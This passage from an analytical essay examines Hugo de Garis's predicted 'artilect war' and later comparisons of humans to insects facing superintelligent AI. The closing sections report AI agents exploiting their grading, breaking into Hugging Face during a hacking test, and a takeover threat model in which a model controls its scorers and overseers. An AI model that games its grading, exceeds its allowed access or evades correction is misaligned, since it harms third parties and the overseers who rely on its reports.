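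The result depends heavily on which war comes first. Most estimates for the Napoleonic Wars are between 3 and 6 million deaths, not 1 million. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864. It killed at least 20 million people, as many as his figure for the First World War, though it was fought half a century earlier with much simpler weapons.

| First war on the curve | Deaths in that war | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
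|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, de Garis's figure | 1 million | 4 to 17 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, a more usual figure | 4 million | 0.8 to 3.6 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion | 20 million | 0.3 to 1.8 billion |

All three rows use the same method and his range for the Second World War, yet the lowest and highest results differ by a factor of more than 50. Three data points are too few to support a forecast 145 years ahead.

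War deaths since 1945 have also been far below the curve. De Garis's figures imply that a major war today would kill between about 600 million and 1.8 billion people, but even on high estimates, no war since 1945 has killed more than about 5 million. He could fairly reply that the great powers have not fought each other directly in that time, and that his figure is for a major war if one happens. In that case, though, the graph is not evidence that a major war will happen.

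De Garis doesn't really need the graph. A full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could already kill billions, mostly through famine, and later weapons may be worse. So "gigadeath" is a reasonable estimate of what an all-out war could do, though it has no bearing on whether Cosmists and Terrans would fight one.

To support the trend, de Garis also cites the number of people who died for political reasons in the 20th century, which he put at 200 million in the February 2001 essay and 300 million in 2008. Both totals include purges and genocides as well as wars, so neither belongs on the curve of war deaths.

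### The audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked people to vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might decide to wipe us out. He had expected about 10% to say yes. He reports that the vote usually split about 50/50, and sometimes 60/40 either way. He concluded that the even split would make the war more bitter.

De Garis at first suspected that people were voting almost at random because the ideas were new to them, so he changed his talks to dwell on the horrors of gigadeath and the Terran arguments. The votes stayed near the middle, and he decided that they must reflect something deeper. But random votes would also have stayed near the middle, whatever he said in his talks. If 100 people each tossed a coin, the result would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 19 times out of 20.

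Even if the votes were sincere, they are weak evidence about the public. People who go to a talk on artificial brains are unusually interested in them, and they voted just after hearing de Garis, who builds such brains, describe the two sides in his own terms. He admits that he picked the names "Cosmist" and "Terran" to favour the Cosmists. The question also omits the size of the risk, so two people who disagree only about that could vote differently. Finally, voters faced no consequences for raising a hand, and de Garis himself expects most people to side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove".

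When de Garis talked to people afterwards, many told him they felt torn, as he did, and only a minority were clearly in one camp. He took this as a sign of how divisive the issue would be. It could just as well be a hopeful sign, because people who see the force of both sides are usually harder to recruit for a war of extermination. A few listeners, however, told him he deserved to be killed if he carried on, and he answered that they were among the first Terrans.

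### Which side he is on

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases and refused to take a side, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for expecting everyone else to choose. In the 2001 draft he writes that "publicly I'm Terran" but "privately I'm Cosmist". He wants humanity to build artilects, but he also wants the public to know the danger early enough to stop people like him.

De Garis is less clear about how far he would go. In the February 2001 essay, he writes that human extinction would be "less significant" than artilects never being born, and concedes that this sounds monstrous. In the draft, he says he is not the kind of Cosmist who would calmly sacrifice a billion people for one artilect. He then asks himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die. He answers that his "cold Cosmist side" would, but the rest of him finds the idea "totally repulsive",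 and concludes that he will have to live with the dilemma. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he describes a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants.

Critics asked why de Garis didn't stop his research. He replied that dangerous machines were decades away, that useful ones would do much good before then, and that others would carry on without him. The last reason is weak, since anyone in a race can use it. But he was not a hypocrite for wanting to build the machines while arguing that others should have a say, and he would have been easier to blame if he had kept quiet about the risk.

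Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a summary of a 90-minute interview from 2026, describes de Garis as still torn between the grandeur of artilects and the danger. He is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions. But he doubts that people can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves, and he still considers an artilect war a serious possibility.

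## How others have used, answered and mocked the image

Critics have made fun of de Garis's predicted war, his robot kitten and his manner, but apparently not of his mosquito comparison. Most people who repeat the comparison take it seriously, and more famous people have since made similar ones about ants.

### Reactions to de Garis

The Transhumanism Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, quotes two harsh-sounding verdicts on de Garis's scenario. It attributes one to Chris Malcolm, a robotics researcher at Edinburgh, who it says called the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that happened to catch the media's attention. In the abstract of the web page the wiki cites, *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) instead calls the idea of a robot takeover "silly" and is surprised that educated people believe it. The abstract doesn't mention de Garis or insects.

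The other verdict, from Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, is "hellish nightmare, as portrayed in films such as the Terminator". The wiki presents this as criticism, but its source is de Garis's own 2005 book, and Warwick shared de Garis's fears. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) wrote of humanity that "before long our reign will come to an end". He probably meant that the future de Garis predicted would be hellish, not that de Garis was foolish to predict it.

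De Garis once asked Warwick which side he was on. Warwick said he was against building artilects, and de Garis "felt a shiver go up my spine". He thought of the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, whose early debates, he says, led to the Russian civil war. The parallel is loose, since the Mensheviks as a party did not join the Whites. According to the wiki, however, Warwick wants to merge with machines, which would make him a Cyborg.

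The press treated the warning more lightly. Bayley told *Vice* readers that AI would kill "me, you, Hugo's grandchildren" and that this sounded "pretty interesting". World Wide Words, a website about English vocabulary, joked that the robot kitten would threaten nobody until it got "hung up on the curtains". In June 2000 Bryan Moss came across a Discovery Channel film that showed de Garis among bombs and human skulls. "Cue sensationalism", he wrote in a mailing-list post titled *Hugo de Garis*. De Garis had some part in the film's gloomy tone, since he had spent three weeks filming for about ten minutes of screen time, partly at a First World War cemetery in Ypres.

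Some people wondered whether de Garis meant his warning. One member of a mailing list doubted that anyone who truly feared extermination would try to build a superior AI. Bradbury (2000), in *Robokitty and Artificial brain building*, replied that nearly all microbiologists and genetic engineers are aware of how others might misuse their work. This is a good answer, because people often carry on with work they believe is dangerous. A colleague asked Goertzel whether de Garis was "truly insane or not", and Goertzel's profile, *Hugo de Garis*, answers that he was not. Goertzel expected any new world war to be about religion, money or national pride, but he called the dilemma over artilects "real and inescapable". A student project at Stanford University said that most people leave such scenarios "to Hollywood", but called them "quite unnerving".

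Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the 2005 book as a kind of religious text. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010), he argues that popular books on AI repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writing. These writers expected God to end a corrupt world soon and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expect technology to do the same by copying human minds into machines. Geraci counts de Garis as a supporting author who deplores the limits of biological minds and suggests that the laws of physics may favour superintelligence.

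This describes the Cosmists' hopes well, and de Garis himself called Cosmism a religion. It fits the mosquito image less well, because the faithful survive in the old stories, whereas artilects might kill Cosmists along with everyone else. A forecast can also resemble religion without being false. Geraci says he is concerned with how such beliefs shape public debate, whether or not the predictions are accurate. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals for new factory robots and where he thinks religion has helped people welcome robots.

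### Why would machines want power?

Two British papers answered the argument more directly. In *The possibility of robot domination*, part of a paper, the AI researcher Blay Whitby accepts that the "more garishly described scenarios" of de Garis and Warwick are logically possible. But in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby (2000) accuses such writers of treating the possible as inevitable. This is fair about the war, which de Garis sometimes called "almost certain", but not about artilects killing humans like mosquitoes, which he presented only as a risk.

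Whitby mainly argues that intelligence doesn't bring power, since the cleverest people have never ruled human societies. That is true, but people differ much less in intelligence from each other than from chimpanzees, over whom they have nearly all the power. Whitby adds in a note that intelligence is not a single scale on which humans and machines can be ranked. This is a stronger objection to de Garis, whose "trillions of trillions of times" figure depends on such a scale.

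Whitby also discussed the political scientist Perri 6, who argued that to take over, robots would need judgement, the ability to act together and a vast amount of practical knowledge. In 6's view, they could acquire all this only by becoming "machine persons", full members of human society. Whitby agreed that the knowledge would be hard to acquire but thought a takeover was still possible. AI companies have since done much of that work by training their models on huge amounts of human writing.

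Whitby then asks why robots would bother to dominate anyone, and suspects that writers have projected human ambition onto them. *Just Another Artifact*, by the Edinburgh researchers Bryson and Kime, makes a similar argument and cites de Garis's 1990 paper, the one that mentions mosquitoes, as a summary of takeover fears. Bryson and Kime think people over-identify with machines. Because humans want power, we assume that anything intelligent must want it too, even though a calculator does arithmetic better than we do without wanting anything.

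This argument works against stories of power-hungry robots, but a person can tread on an ant without any ambition to rule ants. Bryson and Kime's own example shows that a program can also do harm without intending it. They describe an internet worm of the 1980s whose author wanted it to spread to many computers. Because of a mistake, it copied itself repeatedly on each machine until the machine stopped working. They rightly say that the program no more intended this "than a bomb intends to destroy a city".

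An AI might also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any aim would have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Both papers predate this argument and don't address it.

### Anthills and atoms

Three later comparisons are better known than de Garis's. There is no evidence that they were drawn from his, and the idea is easy to think of. Shakespeare had already used a similar one in *King Lear*, where Gloucester says that people are to the gods as flies are to boys, who kill them for sport.

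| Author | Where and when | Comparison | Why the killing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | The AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it has other uses for your atoms | The victim is raw material |
| Stephen Hawking | Answers to questions on Reddit, 2015 | A hydroelectric project will flood an anthill: "too bad for the ants" | The deaths are a side effect |
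| Elon Musk | The documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, 2018 | Road builders "don't hate ants", but the anthill is in the way | The victim is an obstacle |

None of these comparisons depends on irritation, which is why people swat mosquitoes. Hawking said the real risk was competence, not malice. The three are therefore closer to de Garis's story about oxygen than to his mosquito image, and they avoid his problem of explaining how humans could be both too unimportant to notice and a nuisance.

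These comparisons also have a gap. A road destroys one anthill, but about 20 quadrillion ants remain after all our roads and dams. For humans to die out this way, the machine's project would have to cover the whole planet. Yudkowsky's version comes closest to explaining why it might, because a machine that always has a use for more atoms has no reason to stop at one valley. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept Hawking's comparison and still expect most people to survive.

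33rd Square, replying to de Garis in 2012, raised the possibility that AI might ignore us "as we might ignore bacteria in our own bodies". The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because people depend on their gut bacteria but still kill huge numbers of them when they take antibiotics for something else.

### Would people trade with ants?

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace answered the common claim that a superintelligent AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She replied that we would be glad to trade with ants if we could talk to them. They could clean narrow spaces, mend cracks and chase other insects off crops, and we would trade with them just to keep them out of the kitchen. The lack of a shared language prevents such trades, and people and AI systems already have one.

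History supports her argument. Orange growers in southern China have put weaver ants' nests in their trees for about 1,700 years because the ants eat pests, and have laid bamboo bridges between the branches for them. The ants' low rank didn't matter to the growers because the ants were useful.

But usefulness protects only while it lasts. Horses understood commands and worked hard. After cars and tractors arrived, the number of horses and mules Americans kept fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

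Grace is right that a gap in intelligence doesn't rule out trade, since both sides can gain even if one of them is better at everything. But trade doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a day to an AI, and the land that feeds the person would bring in 10 units a day as a solar farm. The AI would do better to take the land, unless taking it cost more than the difference. Grace's argument is strongest for early systems that need people to run power stations and chip factories, and much weaker for a machine that can build its own workers.

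### Would a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that even if people had nothing to sell, an AI that cared about them slightly might leave them alone because doing so would take so few of its resources. He was arguing against Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which de Garis had attacked.

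Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that took all the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing us. Christiano thought an AI could well care that much about existing creatures, just as people care somewhat about much weaker animals. Even so, that year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%.

Soares replied that minds are not automatically kind, since human kindness came from a particular evolutionary history and an AI could end up caring about countless other things. Even if it cared about something close to human welfare, the people who now exist might not be the best way to satisfy it. People are fond of dogs, for example, but have bred some that can hardly breathe. Yudkowsky added in 2024 that an AI would not have a reason to leave Earth its sunlight just because the loss would be small.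 He calculated that Earth's sunlight is the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

So what an AI would give up by sparing us matters only if it already has some concern for us, and the two men disagree about how likely training is to produce that concern. How humans treat insects can't settle the disagreement, because nobody trained humans to care about insects.

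An AI's slight concern for humans may also protect us less than people would hope. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Congress exempted the dam a year later, and the reservoir flooded the fish's main habitat. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and the species survived. An AI that treated us like this would keep a few humans somewhere and use the rest of the planet as it liked.

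### Why there are still mosquitoes

Mosquitoes kill more than half a million people a year, mostly by spreading malaria, and people have tried much harder to get rid of them than the word "swat" suggests. In 1947 governments in the Americas began a campaign against *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries yellow fever. By 1962 they had cleared it from 18 countries, but it came back after they relaxed their efforts.

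The survival of mosquitoes is a counterexample to the idea that a superior species can easily exterminate a pest. But mosquitoes survived mainly because they breed fast and hide well, and humans do neither. Better technology also makes extermination easier. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 11 generations using a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit. Researchers have so far kept these mosquitoes in the laboratory, partly because they worry about the effects on other species. As such tools improve, the survival of mosquitoes will depend more on whether people choose to use them.

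The Rocky Mountain locust is a less encouraging case. In 1875 a single swarm over the American West may have contained trillions of insects. Farmers burned and crushed them, and some states paid bounties, with little effect. Within 30 years the species had disappeared, most likely because settlers had ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs. People exterminated the locust by accident after failing to do so deliberately, which supports Hawking's comparison better than de Garis's.

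### Who still uses his ideas

Some readers drop de Garis's "may". In an undated review, *Why “The Artilect War” by Hugo de Garis is a Must Read*, Cullers writes that in de Garis's view artilects "will" see humans much as we see mosquitoes. She also applies "Gigadeath" to human extinction, though he used it for the war between humans. The Transhumanism Wiki replaces the mosquito image with a medical one, in which artilects may find exterminating us no harder, morally, than we find curing a disease. This comparison makes the killing deliberate and even beneficial, rather than careless.

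Critics of AI also cite de Garis. In *Countdown to Gigadeath*, joebot calls him "the mad prophet of the technocalypse" and lists him among people sounding the alarm while working on human-level AI. The claim that he was still working on it was long out of date, since the essay discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 12 years after de Garis retired.

The American writer Daniel Faggella has taken up the split between Cosmists and Terrans more sympathetically. He argues that people should eventually hand control to a "worthy successor", but only one that is conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. His standard improves on that of de Garis's Cosmists, who value an artilect by its processing speed, although nobody yet knows how to test a machine for consciousness.

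### The warnings of 2026

In November 2026 Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. A model can raise its score by doing a task well or by making the result look good. For a more capable model, the surest way to a high score might be to control the computers that record it and the people who could correct the model.

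In Christiano's argument, the machine only has to outmanoeuvre the people who supervise it, and contempt for a lesser species plays no part. Researchers can also look for early signs, which de Garis's argument never allowed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The attack was a long way from taking over the world, but Christiano's argument predicts that motive.

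Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, expects more attacks of this kind. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, quotes him as saying that we should make AI systems "so they really care about us", or else "we're toast". Hinton believes today's models are conscious because they change their behaviour when they detect a test. The inference is doubtful, since a program might detect a test without feeling anything, but his advice doesn't depend on it. His advice does assume that people can still influence what these machines care about, an idea de Garis dismissed as naive in 2012.

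The timing also differs, since de Garis expected decades of warning. If Christiano is right about the next three years, Cosmists and Terrans won't have time to raise armies.
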